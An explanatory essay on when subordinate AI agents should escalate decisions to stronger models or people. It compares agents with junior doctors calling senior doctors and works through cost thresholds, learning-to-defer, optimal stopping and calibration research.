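# Getting subordinate AI agents to escalate to stronger supervisors at the right moments

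## Junior doctors, AI agents and the ways a call for help can start

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Many systems give this work to a cheap model and keep a stronger model, or a person, in reserve. Escalation means passing a decision or a whole task up to that stronger model or person. Its timing matters because a weak model that never escalates fails on the hard tasks, while constant escalation leaves the strong model doing most of the work. Hospitals have long divided work between junior and senior doctors in a similar way, and researchers have spent decades studying when juniors call their seniors.

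Suppose a resident, a qualified doctor still in specialist training, is covering a ward at two in the morning. One patient's breathing has got worse since midnight, and the treatment the resident chose isn't helping. The resident can try another drug, wait for a blood test, or phone the attending, the senior doctor responsible for the patient, at home. The difference in authority between the two doctors is deliberate. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026), the standards of the body that accredits US residency programmes, makes "graded authority" a core tenet, which means residents earn independence by degrees while senior doctors supervise.

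*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) sets up something similar in software. A small Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, tried to repair bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source code, with the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro available to help. The small model is the executor, which carries out the task from start to finish, and the larger one is the advisor. Alone, Flash repaired 18% of the test bugs for about $11, while Pro alone repaired 62% for about $46. Advice from Pro at the right moment would presumably have saved some of Flash's failed repairs, but somebody or something has to notice that moment.

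Resident and executor are both subordinates: they do the work and may need help. Attending and advisor are both supervisors.

A call for help can lead to advice or to takeover. With advice, the subordinate keeps control, as when a junior doctor phones a senior one. In Sowietzki and colleagues' system, the advisor receives the task and the record of steps so far, then writes back an assessment with suggested next steps. The executor does the work and submits the result. With takeover, the supervisor does the work. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A weak model works by default. On escalation, a strong model receives the instruction, the current screenshot and the most recent steps, and it keeps control until the task ends. In other systems control can return to the subordinate. *Know When to Escalate* (2026)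 describes robots whose local model may regain control after a stronger cloud model has had its turn. An executor can misread or ignore advice, which can't happen after a takeover, but a takeover means paying the strong model's rates for every remaining step.

A call is needed if the subordinate would fail without it, and unneeded if the subordinate would succeed alone. A needed call is missed if it never comes, and late if it comes after the chance of rescue has shrunk. A late call does more harm than the lost time alone, because a robot's wrong move changes the situation in which it must make its next decision, as *Know When to Escalate* points out. A junior doctor who gives a wrong drug also changes the situation for the next decision.

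These definitions are awkward to apply because they all depend on what would have happened otherwise. If the resident rings and the patient recovers, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered anyway. A call can also be needed but not useful. Pro failed on 38% of the bugs when it worked alone, so some calls to it from an executor that is stuck do no good.

One way round the problem is to plant the need in advance. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks, hid or muddled a few necessary facts in each, and gave agents a tool for putting questions to a simulated colleague. Their recall is the share of the gaps that the agent closed by asking, so whatever is missing from 100% is missed calls. Their precision is the share of questions that hit a gap, and the remainder is roughly the unneeded ones. They combine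 the two as a harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The formula gives a low score if either recall or precision is low, even when the other is high. An agent that asks fifty questions to close four gaps out of five has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, and it scores 14.5%. Neither measure accounts for timing, so a question asked after an hour of work on a wrong guess counts the same as one asked at the start.

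### Three reasons for asking

*HiL-Bench* also measures a different kind of asking from the resident's. Trinh and colleagues picked tasks that top models solve about 85% of the time once they have every fact. The agent lacks information about what somebody wants. For example, a database question asks for "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had the facts and 39% when it had to ask for them. A more capable advisor wouldn't fix this serious failure, because it wouldn't know what "quick" means here either.

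A subordinate may also need to escalate because it lacks authority, even when it knows what to do and could do it. A resident, for example, may know how to do a procedure but not be allowed to do it unsupervised. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) use examples from office work to distinguish lack of authority from missing information. "Give Sarah a bonus" leaves open which Sarah and how much, so the agent should ask for the missing details. A step that binds the organisation needs explicit approval even if every detail is clear. They want policy to settle which steps count, so that the model doesn't have to guess from the wording of a request. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation in terms of authority. The agent stops, passes the decision to a person or a more authorised agent, and resumes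 work only when they answer.

The remaining reason to call for help is lack of ability, the main subject of what follows. The subordinate knows what is wanted and has permission, but can't do it reliably or at all. Some inability is easy to spot. *AgentAsk* (2025), a scheme for teams of agents, gives the example of a calculation assigned to a planning agent, which is fixed by sending it to another agent. *AgentAbstain* (2026) includes tasks that the agent's tools cannot perform, which the agent can discover while planning by reading its list of tools. Inability is harder to spot when an executor has all its tools but is wrong about what causes a bug, because checking the list won't reveal the mistake.

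Agents in use rarely seem to stop for this reason. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted 500,000 completed turns of Claude Code, its programming agent, by why the agent had stopped:

| Common reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
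| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

None of these amounts to "this is too hard for me". That doesn't prove agents never stopped for that reason, because Claude did the sorting and some of the choices it offered may have hidden real doubts about its ability. But in most of the cases counted, agents were asking for information or permission.

The reasons overlap in practice. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) arranged medical AI agents in tiers modelled on nurse, physician and specialist. Agents often requested human review when their confidence was high, and most requests made with confidence above 0.9 involved cases that the system rated as high or critical risk. High stakes can therefore justify escalation even when the subordinate is confident.

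### What can start the call

The possible triggers form a rough scale, from those that depend entirely on the subordinate's judgement to those where the subordinate may not know that anyone is watching.

1. The subordinate decides. The resident picks up the phone, or a Claude model consults the advisor tool in Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) at a moment of its own choosing.
2. An outside rule reads the subordinate's internal signals. A language model assigns a probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, as it writes. Sowietzki and colleagues cite a system, STEER, that uses confidence estimates from this source to route single steps of reasoning to a larger model. Wang and colleagues go further inside and compare the weak model's hidden states, the numbers its network computes on the way to an action, with those from its own past successes and failures. Medicine has no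 proper counterpart. The nearest is the ACGME limit of 24 hours of continuous scheduled work, which uses time on duty as a stand-in for fatigue, and what it triggers is relief.
3. An outside rule reads behaviour or the state of the work. Hospital warning scores do this with a patient's vital signs. ARIA, the controller that Sowietzki and colleagues trained, uses how far the task has got, whether the latest output shows an error, and whether the advisor has already contributed.
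4. A checkpoint rule fires at a named event, however easy the case seems. ACGME-I, ACGME's international counterpart, requires programmes to set guidelines for the events on which residents contact supervising doctors. The University of Minnesota's surgeons have a "When to Call the Attending" card for one intensive care rotation, which appears in *Supervision Policy, GME The Institution Manual*. In software, one of the fixed schedules that Sowietzki and colleagues tested brought in the advisor at the beginning and end of a task.
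5. A third party calls. A nurse fetches the attending because a patient is having a seizure. In Kim and colleagues' system one agent's flag can start a case on its way up a tier, whatever its peers think, and a user can tell Claude to consult its advisor, as Anthropic documents.
6. The supervisor watches and steps in. An attending checks the blood results from another room. Experienced users interrupt Claude Code in around 9% of turns, against 5% for new users, by Anthropic's count.

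Only the first of these is self-triggered escalation. The rest are externally triggered, though the boundary is blurry. A rule based on the subordinate's hidden states uses whatever information the model has about its own difficulty with the task, but doesn't wait for the model to act on it. How external a checkpoint rule is depends on who enforces it. A pocket card works only if the resident notices the event and follows the card, and an instruction in a model's prompt has the same weakness. A program that halts the agent at the checkpoint and brings in the advisor doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

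### How senior doctors watch

For *Clinical Oversight* (2007), Kennedy, Lingard, Baker and colleagues watched 12 teaching teams for 216 hours in the emergency departments and general medical wards of two Canadian academic centres, and interviewed 65 participants. They identified four forms of supervisor involvement.

Routine oversight is planned, like the daily round at which a resident presents findings and the attending asks about them. On the scale of triggers, it is a checkpoint rule set off by the time of day. Backstage oversight is at the far end of the scale, where the supervisor rechecks results or examines a patient without the trainee knowing. Electronic records make this easier. A physician in *Supervisory knowing in practice across medical specialities* described sitting in an office during the ward round, reading the notes as they appeared and disagreeing with them aloud.

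Responsive oversight is a double-check or closer involvement in reaction to some cue, and it can start in several ways. The resident can ask for it, a nurse can prompt it, or the attending can notice that something is off. One attending in the study went back to examine a man with severe lung disease because the team wanted to send him home even though his blood gases looked terrible. Nobody on the team had raised the mismatch between their account and his test results.

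In the fourth form, direct patient care, the supervisor judges that the situation is beyond the trainee and takes over as the patient's doctor. In one field note, an attending left the bedside, returned with a drug to slow a racing heart and injected it without discussing the plan with the junior resident. This category describes how much control the supervisor takes, not what prompted the takeover. Kennedy and colleagues had no need to separate the two, but they are separate settings for someone designing an AI system, and any trigger on the list can lead to either advice or takeover.

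In *A collective case study of supervision and competence judgments*, Gilchrist, Hatala and Gingerich (2021) followed ten pairs of attendings and senior residents and found only a loose link between attendings stepping in and thinking a resident was struggling. Attendings went to the bedside because a resident asked, but also because a patient was dying, and once as a matter of routine with "zero concern" about the resident. One attending discovered that a resident had delayed important care overnight and thought less of the resident afterwards, but supervised exactly as before. Another stayed away from team meetings because the resident seemed capable, and learned a couple of days later that some things could have gone better. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately recruited attendings with a reputation for adjusting their supervision, but a supervisor's watchfulness still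 seems an unreliable substitute for a call for help.

### How far the comparison goes

Junior doctors and subordinate AI agents face the same decision. Partway through a task and unsure how it is going, they have to judge whether to bring in a more able supervisor whose time is expensive. Doctors are also worth studying because their mistakes can harm patients, unlike mistakes on a benchmark, and because hospitals have tried many of the obvious ways to get juniors to call for help when they should.

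The comparison is weak in other ways. A resident who calls for help at night may look incompetent to the person who will assess them. A model has no career to protect, so if it doesn't call, the cause must be its training, its instructions or a failure to see the problem. Attendings also hold back on purpose because they believe trainees need some independence to learn. An executor with fixed weights gets no such benefit from struggling alone, so the main reasons to withhold help from it are money and delay.

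Models are also far easier to observe than junior doctors. A developer can log every step an agent takes and, if the weights are open, every hidden state behind it. Many commercial models don't expose their internals, and Sowietzki and colleagues had to work without them. A developer can also repeat a run, whereas a hospital can't put the same patient through the same night both with and without a call for help. Sowietzki and colleagues ran each condition three times. One condition gave a similar amount of advice at random moments, which let them separate the value of good timing from the value of having an advisor at all.

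## When a call for help is worth its cost

A subordinate that has an answer, or a next step in mind, can act on it or pass the matter up. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, treat this as a comparison of two costs. A call costs c_l, the time and effort of the person who takes it. A wrong action costs c_w, which is more than c_l, and a correct action costs nothing. If p is the subordinate's chance of being right, acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, while calling costs c_l every time. The subordinate should therefore escalate when

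c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, which is the same as p < 1 − c_l / c_w

The escalation threshold is 1 − c_l / c_w, where c_l is the cost of a call and c_w is the cost of an error. A call is worth making when the subordinate's chance of success is below this threshold. If an error costs as much as four calls, the threshold is 75%. A subordinate with a 60% chance of success should call, because the expected cost of acting alone equals that of 1.6 calls. At 90%, the expected cost is only 0.4 of a call, so it should carry on. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that no other threshold does as well. With a lower threshold, the subordinate would act alone in some cases where calling has a lower expected cost, and with a higher one, it would make some calls that aren't worth their cost.

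The threshold rises quickly with the stakes. It is 50% when an error is twice as bad as a call, 90% when it is ten times as bad and 98% when it is fifty times as bad. By this formula, a resident, whose mistakes can kill, should call the attending about almost everything. Hospitals don't work like that, partly for reasons the formula leaves out, such as the attending's other patients and the resident's need to learn.

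The idea is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can decline to classify an input, an ability now called a reject option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states this rule for a yes-or-no question. If an error costs 1 and declining costs 0.2, the system should answer yes when the probability of yes is above 80%, answer no when it is below 20%, and decline in between. This is the formula above with c_w set to 1. The system doesn't need the exact probability, because it should answer yes at both 88% and 96%. Likewise, a subordinate only needs to know which side of the threshold it is on.

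Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to declining, regardless of who handles the case next. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) also accounted for how well the second decision-maker performs, and called this learning to defer. They showed that the reject option is the special case in which the second decision-maker does equally well on every input, but performance usually varies. In their example, a model that detects skin cancer is poor at spotting melanomas that lack pigment, so it passes those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should decide itself, however low its confidence.

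### A supervisor who can be wrong

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define the correct answer as whatever the human would have chosen, so their supervisor can't be wrong. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, allows for a supervisor who is right only with probability q. Write γ for the cost of the call and L for the cost of an error, whoever makes it. Calling now costs γ + (1 − q) × L, because the supervisor's own mistakes count too. Acting costs (1 − p) × L as before. The subordinate should call when

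p < q − γ / L

With a perfect supervisor, q is 1 and the earlier threshold returns.

Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1 and a call for help as a loss of 0.15. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the subordinate should call when its own chance of success is below 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75. If the supervisor is right only 60% of the time, that threshold drops to 0.45. A subordinate with a 55% chance of success has an expected loss of 0.45 if it acts alone. Calling the strong supervisor reduces this to 0.25, which is 0.15 for the call plus 0.10 for the supervisor's errors. Calling the weak one increases it to 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.55, because that supervisor is only five percentage points more likely to be right than the subordinate, which is too little to offset the 0.15 lost by calling.

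The formula also covers advice if q stands for the chance that the subordinate succeeds after receiving it. Suppose the advice costs 0.03 and raises that chance to 80%. The total is then 0.23, slightly lower than the 0.25 for takeover by the strong supervisor. If the advice raised the chance only to 75%, takeover would be better.

A single q is a simplification, because supervisors are better at some cases than others. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, if calls were free, the subordinate should call whenever the supervisor is at least as likely as the subordinate to be right on a given case. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) added a cost for each call, which makes a call worthwhile when the supervisor's chance of being right on that case exceeds the subordinate's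 by more than that cost.

Jitkrittum and colleagues studied cascades, which pass an input to a larger model when the smaller one isn't confident enough. A simple cascade uses only the small model's confidence. This works well if the large model is about equally reliable on everything, because a call then helps most where the small model is least confident. If the large model is a specialist, the method works badly because it will send up cases that the small model handles better.

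Escalating whenever a small model is unsure also wastes calls on cases that no model can get right. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes inputs whose recorded features don't determine the answer, so more training wouldn't help. A small model may well be unsure about such a case, but a larger model given the same information can do no better.

The supervisor's reliability can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If a supervisor's q falls by 11 points, the threshold should fall by the same amount.

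Mou and colleagues built a system that uses the supervisor's recent record of right and wrong answers to help decide whether to defer. In tests with simulated experts, it beat methods that ignore time. But it receives the supervisor's results only on the cases it defers, and otherwise keeps the last result it received. If it stopped deferring to a tired supervisor, it would get no evidence that the supervisor had recovered.

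### Calling now or one step later

So far we have assumed that the subordinate decides only once whether to ask for help. An agent halfway through a task can also take another step and then decide. Mathematicians call this kind of problem optimal stopping. At each step, one can stop and choose, or use a little more effort to learn more first.

In Shaikh's version, a junior model writes its answer over a fixed number of steps, T. Each step produces a signal, such as how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. A formula fitted to earlier runs turns the signals so far into a belief, B, which is the estimated probability that the finished answer will be right. B starts at the junior's usual success rate. Each signal then multiplies the odds of success by its frequency in successful runs divided by its frequency in failed runs. If the junior usually succeeds 60% of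 the time, the odds start at 3 to 2. A signal twice as common in failed runs halves the odds to 3 to 4, so B falls to about 43%.

Each step costs κ. The simplest rule compares calling now with finishing alone, and it gives this threshold at step t:

q − γ / L + (T − t) × κ / L

The last term is the cost of the remaining steps, which an immediate call would avoid. Shaikh calls this rule myopic because it leaves out the option of working a little longer before calling.

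A small example shows what that possibility is worth. As before, q is 0.9, a call costs 0.15 and an error costs 1. Each step costs 0.002, the belief is 60% and one step remains. The expected cost is 0.25 for calling now and 0.402 for finishing alone, so by the simple rule the junior calls. But if the last step is equally likely to move the belief to 90% or 30%, the junior should wait. At 90% it should answer alone, at an expected cost of 0.10, and at 30% it should call, at an expected cost of 0.25. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of 0.177, including the step, which is less than the 0.25 for calling now. The junior's expected success hasn't changed, because 90% and 30% average out to 60%. It gains because it can choose differently in the two cases.

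Working backwards from the last step gives the best policy. At that step nothing more can be learned, so the threshold is q − γ / L, or 0.75 here. At each earlier step, the choice is between the cost of calling and the cost of carrying on, which is the cost of one step plus the average cost of the best choice after it. The cost of calling doesn't depend on the belief, but the cost of carrying on falls as the belief rises, because a junior that looks likely to succeed now will probably look likely to succeed later. So each step has a single threshold of belief below which calling has the lower cost.

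This threshold changes during the run. Early on, many costly steps remain, which favours calling at once, but much evidence is also still to come, which favours waiting. In Shaikh's simulation, when each step costs 0.002, the cost is so low that the threshold rises slowly from 2% to 8% over the run, then jumps to 75% at the final step. When each step costs 0.02, the threshold is close to 100% for the first 20 steps, falls to about 20% near step 37 and returns to about 30% by step 39. Shaikh withdrew an earlier draft's claim that thresholds only ever rise.

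The simulation covered 40,000 queries of 40 steps each. The junior would answer 60% of the queries correctly on its own. Its signals came from one distribution on those queries and from another on the rest. The last column below counts one unit for each error and adds the units spent on steps and calls.

| Policy | Correct | Spending per query | Spending plus errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior alone | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0.479 |
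| Always call the supervisor | 90.1% | 0.150 | 0.249 |
| Simple (myopic) rule | 93.4% | 0.129 | 0.195 |
| Finish the answer, then decide | 95.9% | 0.140 | 0.181 |
| One constant threshold, tuned | 95.8% | 0.111 | 0.153 |
| Best changing threshold | 96.0% | 0.111 | 0.151 |

The best policy escalated 40% of queries. The simple rule escalated 68%, with 62% going at the first step. Its opening threshold was 0.75 + 39 × 0.002 = 0.828, far above the belief of 0.6 that every query starts with, so only a strongly favourable first signal could keep a query with the junior. The best policy's changing threshold did hardly better than a single constant one, so someone who can tune one number on past runs may not need the backward calculation.

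The 96.0% is higher than the supervisor's own 90.1%, but Shaikh gives that excess no weight. It comes from assuming that the supervisor is right 90% of the time on every query, however hard. A perfect sorter would keep the 60% of queries that the junior gets right and escalate the other 40%, of which the supervisor would get 90% right, for a total of 60% + 36% = 96%. If the supervisor instead answered correctly every query that the junior gets right and 75% of the rest, its average would still be 90%, but perfect sorting would yield only 60% + 30% = 90%. Real supervisors are probably closer to this second case. When Shaikh later tried two real coding models, the stronger one solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the weaker one had failed. Even so, good sorting can match the supervisor's accuracy with far fewer calls.

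The simulation also makes waiting look safer than it often is. The supervisor's chance of rescue stays at 90% however long the junior has been at work, so the junior can fail to call but can't call too late. On a ward, the patient may get worse while the resident gathers evidence. In the example with one step left, suppose that waiting lowers the supervisor's chance from 90% to 70%. The expected loss is then 0.45 for a call after the bad signal and 0.277 for waiting overall. Waiting now has a higher expected loss than calling immediately, so the junior should call. Calling immediately is the better choice whenever the delay would lower the supervisor's chance below about 75%.

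*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) presents a method for deciding when a treatment policy learned from past records should defer to a clinician. In the paper's example, the policy recommends staying with pills when an expert would switch the patient to injections. At each step, the method compares deferring now with deferring one step later, taking into account the long-term effect of the treatment given in between. It defers now if the benefit over waiting is likely enough to exceed the cost of the clinician's time.

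Because the method accounts for consequences beyond the next step, it can call for help before anything has visibly gone wrong. Joshi and colleagues suggest setting a lower penalty for calls in critical care than in chronic care, which makes calls more frequent. For agents, the equivalent consideration is how much damage a wrong step does. If a junior model writes a bad paragraph, the supervisor can start again with only a few tokens wasted, but if the model deletes a database, the supervisor may be able to recover little of it.

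### The price of misplaced confidence

All these rules require an estimate of the subordinate's chance of success. The estimates should be calibrated, meaning that the subordinate succeeds in about 80% of the cases given an 80% chance.

A constant bias in a subordinate's confidence is the easiest error to correct. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises as the bias grows in either direction, and most of the eight language models they tested were overconfident more often than not. If an error costs as much as four calls, the subordinate should call when its chance of being right is below 75%. A subordinate that overrates that chance by 15 percentage points calls only when the true chance is below 60%. At a true chance of 62%, it estimates 77% and acts alone, at an average cost of 1.52 calls, when calling would have cost 1. An underconfident subordinate makes unneeded calls.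 An operator who knew the size of a constant bias could cancel it by moving the threshold, in the overconfident example up to 90%.

Biases can differ between kinds of cases. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of input. Similarly, if an agent overrates itself on bug repairs but not on database queries, it could use a higher threshold for the repairs.

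Shaikh puts a limit on what wrong beliefs can cost in general. Write B for the best belief that the signals allow and B̂ for the one the system actually uses. If the subordinate chooses between calling now and finishing alone, and uses the threshold at which the two cost the same, then

average excess cost ≤ L × average of |B − B̂|

An error in the belief does no harm if B and B̂ are on the same side of the threshold, because the decision is the same. If they are on opposite sides, the loss is L times the distance from B to the threshold. That distance can't exceed the gap between B and B̂, because the threshold is between them. With a threshold of 0.75, a best belief of 0.55 and a working belief of 0.80, the subordinate fails to call and loses 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20, which is within the bound of 0.25.

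The guarantee fails if the threshold is set wrong. In Shaikh's example, the threshold is 0.5 when it should be 0.75. A best belief of 0.49 and a working belief of 0.51 then lead to different decisions, so a gap of 0.02 causes a loss of 0.26.

Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a cleverer decision rule. The bound doesn't fully support this, because it compares two subordinates that use the same threshold. In the simulation, the simple rule had a cost of 0.195 per query even with correct beliefs, compared with 0.151 for the best policy. Inaccurate beliefs and a poor rule can each add substantially to the cost.

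A junior can be calibrated on average and still be unable to tell which queries to escalate. In Shaikh's simulation, 60% of the junior's answers are right, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every query a 60% chance of success. Shaikh therefore recommends the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), which penalises both uninformative and biased estimates.

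The most harmful cases are those where the junior is wrong but every signal suggests it is right. Shaikh tested this by giving some of the failing queries the signals of successful ones. As the share of failing queries disguised this way rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and escalations fell from 47% of queries to 37%. These drops are about what one would expect. Thirty percent of the failing queries is 12% of all queries, and the supervisor would have answered nine in ten of them correctly, so escalating none of them would lower accuracy by nearly 11 points.

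Raising the threshold can't fix this. The disguised failures look exactly like successes, so any threshold high enough to escalate them would escalate the successes too. An operator could also mistake this for a healthy system, which would show the same fewer calls and lower bills. To notice the trouble, the operator would need evidence besides the junior's own signals, such as a test of the finished work or another model's opinion. Shaikh suggests a light comparison between models.

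### Sharing a supervisor

The rules so far treat the cost of a call as fixed. When many subordinates share one supervisor, each call also uses time the supervisor could have given to the others.

*Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) offers an economic model of this arrangement. Production workers meet some problems often and others rarely. Learning to solve a kind of problem takes resources, and asking someone who already knows takes time. In the resulting hierarchy, workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the exceptional or harder ones to specialists. Learning to solve a problem is soon worth the effort for a worker who meets it every day. Teaching forty workers to solve a problem that each meets once a year would be wasteful, but teaching one specialist whom all forty can ask may be well worth it.

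The time a call takes affects both what workers learn and what they send up. Suppose it takes five hours to learn one kind of problem, and each call about it takes 15 minutes. Learning makes up for the time it took after 20 calls, or after 10 if each call takes 30 minutes. So the shorter the calls, the less workers have to learn and the more they can rely on the specialists. Using a related model, *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2006) finds that low-skilled workers in a hierarchy learn relatively less than they would if everyone worked alone.

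The same quantities limit how many subordinates a supervisor can serve. Say each subordinate meets one problem an hour, can't solve 20% of them, and takes 15 minutes of the supervisor's time per call. Each uses an average of three minutes of the supervisor's time per hour, so one supervisor can serve 20 subordinates. If the subordinates also asked for help with a quarter of the problems they could have solved, calls would double and the supervisor could serve only ten.

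Some evidence from real workplaces suggests that the arrangement is worthwhile. Garicano and Hubbard (2016), in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, fitted a model of this kind to data on lawyers and estimated that hierarchy raises production by at least 30% compared with offices whose lawyers don't divide the work this way. They describe the effect as substantial but not dramatic, because lawyers' problems are diverse and the solutions tend to be tailored to each case. Coding agents may face a similar limit when hard bugs have little in common.

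A weak model doesn't always need to learn the common cases, however. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of inputs, in which the expert handles the larger group perfectly. The model is too simple to learn both groups and may do badly on both if it tries. It does better by learning the smaller group and leaving the larger one to the expert. But this example assumes that calls to the expert cost nothing. When each call has a cost, the total adds up if the model sends up most of the work, so it has more reason to learn the common cases, as Garicano's workers do.

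Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, capping the share of cases a system may escalate is equivalent to setting some fixed cost per call. Suppose six cases are waiting, and a call would raise the chance of success by 70, 55, 40, 35, 20 and 10 percentage points. If a call costs 15 points, the first five cases are worth a call. If the supervisor has time for only three, the first three should get the calls, as they would if a call cost between 35 and 40 points. A subordinate that sees only its own case can't work out that cost, so someone who can see the whole queue has to set it, even if the subordinate estimates its own chance of success.

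How far this applies to AI depends on who the supervisor is. An operator can run many copies of a strong model at once, so a call to one costs money and causes some delay, and a fixed price per call is often a fair description. A person who supervises agents has limited time, like the attending. Garicano's workers also have an advantage over residents and weak models because they know at once when they meet a problem they haven't learned to solve.

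## Recognising that one is out of one's depth

In 2005 Charles Friedman and colleagues tested whether doctors know when their diagnoses are wrong. They wrote up 36 difficult cases in internal medicine, often leaving out the scan or biopsy that would have led straight to the answer, and gave nine cases to each of 72 senior medical students, 72 residents and 72 faculty physicians. After making a diagnosis, each participant rated from 1 to 4 how likely they would be to ask for further help, which the researchers used as a measure of confidence. A participant's level of confidence was appropriate if they were confident and right, or doubtful and wrong.

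The first two columns of figures below come from *You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right* (Today's Hospitalist, 2005), except the students' 26%, which is calculated from an overall average of 40%. The last column shows how someone who doubted every diagnosis would have scored.

| Group | Diagnosis was right | Judged correctly whether it was right | Score for doubting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
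| Students | about 26% | 78% | about 74% |
| Residents | 44% | 63% | 56% |
| Faculty | 50% | 64% | 50% |

According to Friedman, the students seem to know their limits best because the cases were too hard for them and they could tell. But they did only four points better than someone who doubted everything, while residents did seven points better and faculty 14.

In every 100 cases, residents were confident in about 15 wrong diagnoses and doubted 22 right ones. If they had called an attending whenever they were in doubt, they would have made 63 calls, 22 of them unnecessary, and missed 15 of the 56 calls they needed to make. Friedman warns that an unnecessary call can do harm, because the advice may lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis.

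Meyer and colleagues (2013) found less awareness of difficulty. They gave 118 American internists two easier and two harder cases in stages, from the patient's history to test results, and asked at each stage for a diagnosis and a confidence rating out of 10. The doctors got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. They asked for more reference material on the harder cases but generally didn't ask for more tests or consultations, according to CRICO's *Bold and Wrong*, a podcast page from the insurer of Harvard's hospitals.

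Friedman's doctors leaned towards doubt and Meyer's towards confidence, possibly because the researchers asked them different questions. Doctors lose nothing by wanting help in an experiment, so one who is fairly sure may still ask for it. The kind of task may matter too. In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, which had participants match skin images to diagnoses, students were the most overconfident group. Students can find a picture familiar without having learned the condition it shows.

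All of these researchers asked about particular cases, whereas *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed research on whether doctors can rate their own skills, such as giving injections or reading scientific papers critically. The review found 17 suitable studies, with 20 comparisons between doctors' self-ratings and an outside measure. Seven comparisons showed a positive relationship, and the other thirteen showed little relationship, none or an inverse one. Among 93 clinicians who practised injections on a model knee, the more confident ones tended to do worse (correlation −0.25). Thirty Australian doctors in their first year after qualifying scored below their own ratings on all seven practical skills tested.

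The studies of doctors' self-assessment were mostly small, and Davis and colleagues called the evidence "suboptimal in quality". Still, several found that the least skilled doctors assessed themselves least accurately. This is awkward for escalation that relies on subordinates to recognise when they need help, because the least skilled doctors need it most often.

### Noticing trouble with the case in hand

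The education researchers Kevin Eva and Glenn Regehr argue that doctors rarely need to rate their general ability, but do need to notice when the patient in front of them calls for more care. *Defining and tracking medical student self-monitoring using multiple-choice question item certainty* terms the general judgement self-assessment and the moment-to-moment one self-monitoring. A doctor who is self-monitoring might ask, "Do I need to check this?"

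Eva and Regehr separated the two by measuring both in the same people. They told participants to answer general knowledge questions only when they felt confident and to put off the rest. In a second round, participants had to guess at the ones they had put off. Participants also estimated how many questions they would get right, or had got right, in total.

Eva and Regehr tested self-assessment by comparing people's estimates of their total scores with their actual scores, and found a poor match across people. To test self-monitoring, they compared the questions each person got right with the ones that person got wrong. People put off more of the questions they would get wrong, and when they did choose to answer one of these, they took longer to decide.

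Someone can misjudge their overall score and still recognise which questions are beyond them. Suppose a person expects to get 45 questions out of 60 right and gets only 30. If they put off 20 questions and would have got 18 of those wrong, they were good at spotting the questions they couldn't answer. The second round is essential because it shows what would have happened without the option to put a question off, a check that is seldom available on a real ward.

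*Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes calibration from resolution, which is how well a person's confidence separates the cases they get right from the ones they get wrong. It describes an experiment by Koriat and Goldsmith in which participants lost money for wrong answers but not for withheld ones. When participants later had to answer the questions they had withheld, they were much less likely to be right than on the questions they had chosen to answer.

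The pattern also holds in Canada's high-stakes medical licensing exam, where 3,597 candidates spent an average of 68 seconds on questions they first answered wrongly and 57 seconds on the others. They flagged 10.0% of their wrong first answers for another look and changed 24.0%, compared with 5.8% and 8.4% of their right ones. All three differences were larger among stronger candidates.

These signals are real but weak. Candidates left 90% of their wrong first answers unflagged, so a supervisor who waited for a flag would miss most errors. The differences are also averages over many questions, so a supervisor can infer little from a single slow answer.

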